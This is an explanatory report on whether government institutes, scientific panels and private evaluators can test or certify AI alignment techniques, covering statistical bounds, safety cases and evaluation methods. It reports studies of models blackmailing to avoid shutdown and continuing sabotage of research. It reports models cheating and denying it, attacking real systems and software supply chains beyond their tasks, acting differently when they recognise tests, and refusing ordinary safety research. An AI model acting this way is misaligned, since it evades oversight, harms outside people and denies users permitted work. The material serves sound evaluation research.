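# Independent scientific bodies as judges of whether AI alignment techniques work

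## The dispute and the bodies that might settle it

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims their developers intend. An alignment technique is a method of training or checking a system for that purpose, such as rewarding a model for admitting what it doesn't know or scanning its internal computations for signs of deception. Developers, the companies and other organisations that train the most capable models, publish such techniques with evidence that they work, but rival developers don't have to believe that evidence. Since 2023 governments have set up several scientific bodies to study advanced AI, and private testing organisations work alongside them. In principle one of these could rule on whether a technique does what its inventors report.

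Suppose developer A announces a training method that stops its models from deceiving users. Developer A trained one copy of a model with the method and one without, then gave both several thousand tasks in which the model could gain by lying. In one programming task, for example, the code fails its checks, but the model could still report success. The copy trained without the method lied in 8% of the tasks, and the copy trained with it lied in less than 1%. Developer B doubts the result. To adopt the method, B would have to retrain its own models, delay a release and perhaps sell a somewhat weaker product.

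A has a product to sell, but that is probably not the most important reason to doubt its claim. A also wrote the test tasks, which may resemble the tasks it trained on. If they do, the model may have learned to be honest only on tasks like those. The model may also have recognised that it was being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behaved better than it would with a real user. Both problems are worse for a claim about deception than for one about, say, arithmetic, because someone who reads only the answers can't tell a model that deceives well from one that doesn't deceive. B trains on different data with different methods, so a result that holds for A's models may not hold for B's.

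In most sciences, B would repeat the experiment, but here it would need A's training code and data, which are trade secrets. A would also have little reason to trust a failed replication from B, which saves money if the replication fails. Both have a stake in the result, and they lack an arbiter, meaning a body whose verdict on a disputed claim both parties agree to act on. An institute could do excellent work on A's method and still not be an arbiter if B remains free to disregard its findings.

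### Testing, assessing and certifying

An outside body could do at least three different jobs for A and B, and discussions of "independent verification" tend to run them together.

One is testing, or evaluation, which means running structured tests of what an AI system does or can do. Here the tester would write tasks that A had never seen and count how often each of A's two models deceived. This would be the most direct evidence anyone could bring to the dispute, but also the narrowest. It would cover only those models on those tasks in that month, and A will have a new model within months.

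In a scientific assessment, by contrast, experts review existing research and state what it supports and how confidently, without running experiments of their own. A familiar example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. Assessors would read A's paper, any replications and any criticism. They might conclude with moderate confidence that this kind of training lowers measured deception, but find little evidence on whether the effect lasts. That conclusion would apply more to a family of techniques than to A's in particular. If A is the only developer to have published on the method, the assessors would have only A's evidence to review.

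Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that something meets a stated standard. A certifier needs a standard set before the test, such as a maximum number of deceptive answers on specified tasks under specified conditions, and the authority to declare a pass or a fail. Test results can inform certification, but without a standard there is no basis for deciding whether they are a pass or a fail.

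In car safety, people have had decades to work out who should do which of these jobs. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) contrasts AI with cars, for which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs crash tests with dummies, analyses and publishes the data, and sets national standards. But under American law, manufacturers, not the agency, certify that their vehicles meet those standards, and the agency checks afterwards. So a respected public tester need not be a certifier, even where a detailed standard exists.

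### The government institutes

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The trade association ADS, in *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), dates the renaming to 14 February 2025, when the technology secretary announced it in Munich. The OECD's directory entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), dates it a month earlier. The institute began inside the science and technology department and now sits in the Cabinet Office. It is a unit of government with no statute of its own, so it has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

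The AI Security Institute describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and developing and testing mitigations. A mitigation is any measure that reduces a risk, and A's training method would qualify. Of all the public bodies considered here, the institute has the stated mission closest to the dispute. It also works directly with developers, and lists a research agreement with Google DeepMind among its recent work. But its mission covers only testing mitigations, not approving them, and its position is already awkward. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

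The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows President Trump's order of 29 September 2026, described in a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use. The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick charged the centre in 2025 with developing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and with helping industry write voluntary standards.

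NIST publishes the centre's full list of tasks in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of adversaries and represents US interests abroad, partly to guard against foreign regulation it considers burdensome. Alignment is not on the list. The closest task is looking for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour, which is related to deception, but that task concerns adversaries' systems and so does not cover A and B if both are American.

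The centre does have access to American models. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier agreements. But B might never learn what the centre found about A. The earlier agreements made no provision for publishing results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and ABC News reported that by November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether. The centre's place in government is also unsettled. Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relayed a report that three of its senior officials were to move to the White House.

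A separate American process looks more like certification than anything the centre does, because it includes a standard, a measurement and an official ruling. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order has security agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models cross the threshold and are therefore "covered frontier models". Developers who choose to take part give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

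The ruling, though, is about how much damage a model could do in skilled hands, not whether a training method made it honest. Under Section 3(c), the order also cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, in which it includes alignment with human values, to AI security, meaning protection against threats such as cyberattacks. The government can act forcefully on security. According to the Service's brief, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Some proposals in Congress would require certain models to be evaluated before release, which would change which models are tested more than what the tests are for.

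Outsiders have trouble judging even the cyber process. Officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August, but the White House had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, which leaves no outside technical experts to catch mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessing while agencies keep the final decision, an arrangement modelled on FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services. The same division of labour would be worth having in any scheme for certifying alignment techniques, where mistakes would be harder to spot than in a test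 of hacking skill.

The institutes also meet as a group. Ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no founding treaty. Members compare methods and have run joint testing exercises. According to NIST, they met in San Diego in December 2025 and discussed good practice and open questions in automated evaluation with people from industry. Common methods would help a good deal if A and B were in different countries, but the network itself does not judge developers' claims.

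### The panels and the private evaluators

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Drawing on advice from experts nominated by some thirty countries and several international organisations, the report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well technical safeguards work. Those safeguards include alignment techniques, so the report could well include a paragraph on A's method. Its mandate is political and has no legal force, and it makes no policy recommendations.

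The United Nations has a newer and more formally established body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created by resolution in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are to produce a yearly summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, excluding military uses. The summary is meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Like Bengio's group, the panel assesses research. It has no mandate to test a company's model or take up one developer's complaint about another.

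The European Union's panel is the only one of the three established by binding law. Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The experts advise on which models pose systemic risk, help develop methods for evaluating them, and can send the AI Office a formal alert when they suspect a model of posing a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can then demand information and evaluate the model itself. Since the code of practice that accompanies the Act counts loss of control among the systemic risks, the panel might consider a failed alignment technique this way. But it would consider the failure only as evidence about one dangerous model, and the Commission would make the decision, so B could not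 ask the panel to rule on whether A's method is sound.

Private evaluators have no public mandate and work by agreement with developers. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, in London, specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo has come closer to the case of A and B than any of the official bodies. In 2025 it and OpenAI jointly tested a training method meant to stop models from acting covertly. Covert behaviour fell sharply, but the trained models also recognised tests more often, which may explain some of the fall. A sceptical rival would also object that the method's developer helped run the study.

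The table sets out the jobs that each body's mandate, or its practice in the case of the private evaluators, gives it.

| Body | Basis | Tests AI systems | Assesses research | Certifies alignment techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government unit, no statute | Yes, mitigations included | Not its main job | No |
| US centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | Commerce secretary's direction | Yes, mainly for security risks | No | No |
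| International network of institutes | Agreement among members | Joint exercises only | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Political mandate from a summit | No | Yes | No |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly resolution | No | Yes | No |
| EU scientific panel | AI Act, Article 68 | Advises; the Commission evaluates | Advises the AI Office | No |
| METR, Apollo Research | Agreements with developers | Yes | No | No |

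Certificates for AI exist outside this list. Under the AI Act, an outside body must confirm that some high-risk systems, such as certain biometric ones, comply with the law. Companies can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its use of AI. A could hold that certificate for its management procedures even if its training method had no effect. Neither scheme includes a test for whether a technique stops a model from deceiving people, and none of the bodies in the table has the task of writing one.

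## What a certificate would have to claim

Developer A's announcement is too vague to certify. A says that its training method stops its models from deceiving users, but doesn't specify which models, what counts as deception or how many lies would be acceptable. If scientific body B ran an honest test and found one lie, B could call the claim false while A still called it true. Before testing, A and B need to agree on a claim that some results would support and others would refute.

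### The parts of a testable claim

Such a sentence has seven parts. The table gives one way to write A's claim in this form, with numbers that are only examples.

| Part | A's announcement | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | A training method | Version 2 of a written recipe, covering the data, the scoring of answers and the stage of training |
| Models covered | A's models | Two named models, in fixed versions |
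| Property promised | No deception of users | No reports of success on programming tasks when the code has failed its checks |
| Conditions of use | Not stated | Programming in English, with access to files but not the internet, and A's usual safeguards on |
| Tolerated failure rate | Not stated | At most 1% of tasks in which the code fails, and at most a quarter of the rate in a copy trained without the method |
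| Confidence level | Not stated | 95% for each figure |
| End of validity | Not stated | Any further training, new tools, a confirmed rate above 1% in real use, or twelve months |

A would probably dislike the right-hand column because it claims much less than A's announcement did. But a tester can only look for failures that someone has described. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recalls experiments from the year before in which models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. It then describes four other kinds of failure in models acting on their own: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, coaching whistleblowers and mislabelling. A certificate against blackmail would not have covered any of these four.

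The conditions of use can change the result just as much. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had left live internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five. It would be wrong to quote that as the failure rate of a model with its safeguards on and no internet connection. It would be more dangerous to quote a clean result from a sealed test for a model with internet access.

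A certifier can specify which models a certificate covers by naming them or by defining a class. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes the simpler approach, naming models. It covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic extended its conclusions about two models to future models within a specified scope. A class is more useful to a developer that releases a new model every few months, but someone has to decide whether each new model belongs to it.

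Some events that end a certificate's validity may be outside the developer's control. Anthropic listed the assumptions under which its assessment of Opus 4.6 would hold for later models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR wanted to add the assumption that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. METR worried that another company might have weaker safeguards and so give the model more chances for sabotage. Under such a rule, a customer's decision could void the certificate even if the developer had changed nothing.

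The tolerated rate in the table has two parts, a ceiling of 1% and a drop relative to an untreated copy. The comparison is necessary because a low rate of lying alone doesn't show that the technique worked. A's model may have rarely lied to begin with, or A may have changed something else at the same time. Users care about the ceiling, while B cares more about the drop because it has to decide whether to adopt the method.

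### What a clean record is worth

A's results could meet the 1% ceiling. Suppose it ran 5,000 tasks and the treated copy lied in 30 of them. The observed rate is 0.6%, and the standard calculation gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.8%. But a coding assistant that lied at that upper rate would make 8,000 false reports over a million such tasks. For more serious kinds of deception, B would want a much lower rate, and then the best result a tester can hope for is no failures at all.

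Even that result leaves room for some failures. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, so a clean record would be less than 5% likely at any higher failure rate. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

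Ten thousand clean trials therefore give a bound of 0.03%, which is compatible with up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and lowering it to one in a billion takes about three billion, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates for ordinary software. A single failure in the 10,000 trials would raise the bound from 0.03% to about 0.047%.

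Kaur (2026), who works in the research lab of a security vendor, applies this arithmetic to public safety tests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 prompts. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand prompts would have a 59% chance of a clean score on it. Such tests can still detect more frequent misbehaviour. If it occurs in 1% of prompts, 299 prompts are enough to hold the chance of a wrongly clean score below 5%. Comparing two models takes many more. A tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. A's reported fall, from 8% to under 1%, is large enough that a few hundred tasks per copy would probably show it.

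The confidence level sets a tolerated rate of error. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a one in twenty chance of passing a test at 95% confidence. If A trained twenty such versions and tested them all, there is a 64% chance that at least one would pass, so a certifier needs to know about every attempt, not only the successful one. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for AI regulation, argues that regulators and the law must openly accept that the true rate may exceed the certified one. Its framework uses Hoeffding's inequality, a very general and cautious bound. At 95% confidence, 10,000 trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 1.2% under that inequality, forty times the limit given by the rule of three. So A and B would have to agree on the formula as well as the test, or A might have to retrain a model that was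 already safe enough.

All of these figures assume that the trials are independent, but test writers rarely produce 10,000 unrelated tasks. More often they write a few hundred templates and vary them, and a model that handles one variant well tends to handle the others from that template well too. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per template and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 tasks count as roughly 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.1%. For a bound of one in a million, this is probably a bigger obstacle than computing cost, because a large developer could pay for three million runs, but somebody would have to think of three million tasks that differ in ways that matter.

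A model that works as an agent also gets many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent has failed all ten of a tester's trials on each step. If each failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, it can make at least 169 attempts before the tester can no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the task is at most 1%. If the agent keeps the steps it has already passed, it can make only 10. The test record is the same in both cases, so A's conditions of use should specify how many attempts a model gets and whether it can save its progress.

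### When the bound lapses

Running more trials cannot fix a test that differs from real use. Kaur describes an extreme case in which a model fails on only one kind of request, which makes up almost none of the test but almost all of real use. Such a model could have a clean test record and still fail nearly every time a customer uses it. Without some further reason to think the test resembles real use, a clean record gives no upper bound on failures in use.

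Kaur also measured how much benchmark prompts can differ from real use, by comparing two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Most of the real queries were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks match deliberate attacks. The gap might be smaller for A, which could draw its test tasks from its customers' programming work if its privacy rules allow it.

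Evaluation awareness is another reason test results might not carry over to deployment. Suppose A's model can tell a test from a customer's project and lies only to customers. The test tasks could match real use in every respect that A thought of and still not reveal the lies. Running 10,000 tasks would not provide 10,000 separate pieces of evidence either, because the model would follow the same policy of behaving well during tests in all of them. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the premise that test results carry over to deployment the transport assumption, and they say explicitly that the test itself does not check it.

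The bound also depends on the grader, the person or program that decides whether each answer was a lie. If the grader catches only half the lies, a clean record of 10,000 tasks gives a bound of 0.06% instead of 0.03%. If it misses one kind of lie every time, there is no bound for that kind. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an example of missed cases. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts for incidents in which its models had broken into real systems and found three, but the search had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Lies may be harder to detect than break-ins, because break-ins leave traces such as network addresses, while a plausible lie about a piece of code may leave none.

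A tester can check a grader by training a model to lie on purpose, mixing its answers in with the others, and having the certifier count how many of the lies the grader catches. Kaur recommends this kind of positive control for any test whose clean result will be used as evidence, and observes that developers often build suitable models but almost never publish the detection rate.

### Safety cases

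Some of these gaps call for argument more than for further trials. Engineers make such arguments in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry adopted the format in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other safety-critical industries followed.

A's top claim would be the sentence in the table. A would try to establish it with four supporting claims: the treated copy lied in fewer than 1% of the test tasks, the tasks resemble customers' work, the grader catches nearly all lies, and the model behaves the same way when it has no sign of a test. The upper bound supports only the first claim. B could accept that number and still reject the case because it doubts the last claim.

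Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* contains a much larger argument of this kind. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims, one of which is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. Four subclaims support this one, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question, and direct tests of those models. Each subclaim concludes only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the overall "very unlikely" depends on the four being reasonably independent. If Anthropic judged its earlier models by similar tests, a model's ability to recognise tests would weaken two of the subclaims at once. Anthropic lists more widespread evaluation awareness among the report's limitations.

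Reviewers can dispute such a case step by step. In March 2026 METR graded each claim in an earlier Anthropic case, for Opus 4.6, on whether the evidence was clear, whether the reasoning held, and whether METR agreed. It agreed with three of the four main claims. It was uncertain about the other claim, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because the model could probably recognise artificial scenarios. METR also objected that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on the model's abilities was a small survey of its own staff.

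METR nevertheless accepted the conclusion that catastrophic risk from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It was confident partly because of evidence outside the argument: the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A rival with money at stake could reach the opposite verdict from the same grades, because nobody had set in advance how many weak steps a sound case may contain.

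A reviewer may also agree with a developer that the risk is low but disagree about whether a model has crossed the developer's threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models that existed in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The agreement on risk matters more for general advice to the public, but a certifier would have to decide whether the models had crossed the threshold.

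Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that AI researchers have borrowed the format of safety cases without the main practice behind it. In aerospace, they argue, engineers call an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and flight tests are only one part of the case. Safety cases for AI tend to start after training and amount to a report that the developer looked for problems and found none. Some also cite evidence for a claim without explaining why it supports the claim. The criticism is fair, and it applies especially to A, which is about a training method and therefore about development. But a careful record of training decisions would be weaker evidence for A than the equivalent record would be for an aircraft's safety, because engineers have a well-tested theory of why wings break and nobody has a comparable theory of why models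 lie.

### From A's models to B's

Even a sound certificate for A's two models would not settle whether the method works on B's models. The method may work because of something in A's earlier training. For example, A's models might already have learned to express doubt, so that the method only has to strengthen a habit that B's models lack. Or B's models might be better at recognising the training tasks, and learn to be honest only on those.

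Assurance about one model may not carry over to the next, even within one company. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and abilities for Opus 4.5's record to count in its favour. After seeing non-public details of the changes, METR judged that they were plausibly too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It classed this as a minor issue, meaning one very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. B would have less evidence than Anthropic did, because it would have no older model of its own trained with A's method.

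*Lumos* (2025) describes a system for certifying language models and reports results for two small models from different developers, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. For each of ten prompts, combined with 50 randomly sampled attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, the system calculated a lower bound, at the stated confidence, on how often each model would respond safely. The median lower bound was 57% for Llama and 77% for Qwen. On one prompt it was 4% for Llama and 54% for Qwen. The ranges of possible values overlap, so the true rates may be closer than these bounds suggest. Still, a certifier who required a lower bound of at least 50% on that prompt would have passed Qwen and failed Llama. The experiment compares models, not training methods, so it shows only that a certificate applies to the specific model tested.

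To test whether the method transfers, B would have to apply it to its own models, and A would have to give B's engineers detailed enough instructions to do so. B would train several copies of its models with the method and several without, because a single pair might differ by chance. An outside tester would write the tasks, check the grader on planted lies from both companies' models, and decide before training began how large a drop in lying would count as success. A's engineers should probably inspect B's training. Otherwise, if the method failed, A could say that B had applied it badly, and nobody could tell whether that was true.

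Adding more developers is of limited help, because there are too few for counting alone to show that the method works at others. If it worked at all three developers tested, the calculation behind the rule of three would still put the upper bound on the share of developers where it fails at 63%, even if the three were a random sample, which they would not be. B would need some account of why the method works, such as evidence that it changes the same internal process in every model, and then a check that its own models have that process.

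### Why a proof was easier to certify

Mathematicians certified something far larger in a day. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The next day the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared it correct.

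The Lean and Mathlib communities' statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives four grounds for certifying the proof. Experts had vetted the formal wording of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same exported file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in that file was the hypothesis as Mathlib words it. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the files and instructions for repeating the check, so a sceptic doesn't have to trust Alpöge or the people who certified the proof. The check needs a computer with a lot of memory, and the fastest checker finished in under four minutes.

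B doesn't have that option because it can't download A's model or training data. Even if it could, a second round of tests might give a different count, since a language model's answers vary from run to run. Unlike the proof, A's certificate would also lapse with the next round of training.

Lean's users still had to agree on what the theorem's words meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The same post discusses 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. A's certificate could mislead in the same way if it were correct about failed code checks but customers took it to cover deception in general. An expert can usually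 find the mismatch in Lean by reading the formal statement, but there is no formal definition of deception to compare with A's test tasks.

The checkers were fallible too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents had been finding vulnerabilities in Lean's official checker, with two post-mortems in August alone. Lean's developers responded by supplying four more checkers, including two with mathematical proofs of their reliability. The same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Having several teams test A's model would not give the same protection if the model could recognise tests in general, because it could then fool every team in the same way.

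The Lean community had considered that the proof's source files might contain code designed to interfere with a checker, so they ran the checks on an exported copy that contained only data and could not run code. The nearest equivalent for A's model would be to work out from its stored parameters, without running it, whether it would lie to a customer. Researchers can't yet do that reliably.

The timing in the Lean case would be easier to copy. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* well before there was a proof to judge by it. A neutral body could likewise write out the seven parts of a claim about deception, including the tolerated rate and how to calculate it, before A or B had a result to defend.

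## How government institutes test AI systems, and whether they have the expertise

If developers A and B took their dispute to a government institute, its staff would probably start with a procedure they know well. The UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, though it had shared the results mainly with government and AI companies. Details of two early tests are public. The UK institute ran them with its American counterpart in late 2024, when both were called AI Safety Institutes (AISIs).

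### Two joint tests in 2024

The institutes first tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that October, and then OpenAI's o1, released in December. The developers gave the institutes access for a limited period before each release.

Staff first chose which dangers to test for. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested Claude on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tested the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1 on the first three. Most of these tests measure capability, meaning what a model can do, but A's claim is about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a model might be very good at deceiving people and almost never do it.

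To test hacking ability, the US institute used Cybench, a public set of 40 competition challenges in which the model must find hidden text called a flag. The UK institute tested o1 on 47 challenges, 15 public and 32 private. Private challenges are a more reliable test because the solutions to public ones may be in a model's training data.

The institutes' software ran the model in a loop. It sent the model a description of the task and the available tools, and the model proposed a command. The software ran the command in a sealed virtual environment, added the output to the record, and prompted the model for the next one. On Cybench, o1 failed a challenge if it did not submit the flag within 100 messages. The US institute ran every challenge ten times.

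Before the full run, staff tried a smaller development set of tasks, read the results, and fixed prompts and environments that were holding the model back. Some bugs survived into the full run with o1, so staff returned to the development set and then reran everything. Such repairs make sense when testing capability, because a broken tool can make a dangerous model look harmless. But in A's case, if staff reworded the prompts after seeing how often A's model lied, whoever lost could blame the rewording. Staff would have to settle the wording on other models first and then keep it fixed.

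Grading was easy because a flag, the hidden string a model must find, is either right or wrong. o1 solved 45% of the Cybench challenges at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best comparison model. The average success rates for a single attempt were 35% and 30%. The ten-attempt score suits hacking because an attacker can keep trying and will know when an attempt has worked. The same score would overstate how often a model lies, because a model that lies in 1% of independent attempts would lie at least once in ten attempts on about 9.6% of tasks (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

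The institutes showed their first findings to the developer before release and published technical reports. The UK institute withheld its biology findings on Claude. In both reports, the institutes warn that users with more time will probably find ways to get more out of the models, and state that the results do not indicate whether the system is safe or appropriate for release. That disclaimer is sensible for a few weeks' work, but it means the institutes expressly declined to give the kind of verdict A and B would be asking for.

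### Tests of what models choose to do

The UK institute has since studied something much closer to A's question. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. They chose this because AI companies increasingly use their own models as research assistants, and an assistant that secretly undermined safety work could make later models more dangerous. They tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.

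A second model, the evaluator, simulated the research assistant's job by playing the user and inventing the tools' output, following a written scenario. Each scenario specified the purpose and method of the research, whether the research might lead to the tested model's replacement, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. One purpose was to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. The evaluator could rewind the conversation and try again if the model refused or said it might be in a test.

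Souly and colleagues found no sabotage in any of the four models. A grading model had flagged a few conversations, but people read a sample of these and found only false alarms. Usually, the tested model had a reasonable reason for doing the task imperfectly.

The clean result is evidence, but it is hard to say how strong. Nobody had a confirmed case of sabotage to tune the grader on, so its miss rate is uncertain. Anthropic has tried to address this problem in its own audit by planting bad models. A person working with an automated auditing agent picked out three models trained to sabotage openly and did not flag two harmless ones. Three out of three is a good start, but the planted models were not subtle, and by the previous section's calculation the result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%.

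The institute also found, unexpectedly, that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, especially when its purpose was to reduce a model's autonomy. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help the institute's staff format text from the scenarios because the research involved deception. Refusals matter in testing because a model that declines a task has no chance to sabotage it. If A's method made its models refuse more often, the number of lies could fall without the models becoming more honest.

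UK AISI's follow-up study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, tested four later Claude models in 297 scenarios. It again found no spontaneous sabotage, and the two newest models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, almost never refused. If the scenarios were fully independent, this result would only put the rate of spontaneous sabotage below about 1%, and they are not, because many of them share elements.

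In a harder test, the institute gave each model a work history in which an earlier assistant had already begun to sabotage the research, then checked whether the model would correct the sabotage or continue it. Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued from a history that included thoughts of sabotage, its private reasoning differed from what it told the user 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute doesn't know why. The test is useful because it distinguishes models that all looked the same in the first one. But the 7% is not an estimate of how often Mythos Preview would sabotage work in real use, because a model might seldom inherit such a history there.

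By September 2026 the institute was finding bad behaviour at much higher rates. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's model before its release. The model was told only to complete a hacking exercise, but it sometimes went outside the exercise and attacked the software supply chain, tampering with code that other people's programs depend on. It invented identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two earlier OpenAI models did so less often. The institute had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, so customers should see a lower rate. But the result shows that a government test run with a developer's cooperation can find bad behaviour, which B might have doubted.

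*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK institute tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. An automatic grader that checks only for the right flag would have counted some of these cases as honest successes, so cheating can also distort capability scores.

Still, all of these are tests of finished models. Opus 4.7 did better than Mythos Preview on the harder sabotage test, but the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which part of Opus 4.7's training was responsible. Testing A's claim requires comparing a treated copy of a model with an untreated one, and none of these published tests did that.

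### Models that recognise a test

The institute has measured evaluation awareness more carefully than most. Souly and colleagues counted how often a model mentioned, without prompting, that it might be in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. An early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively.

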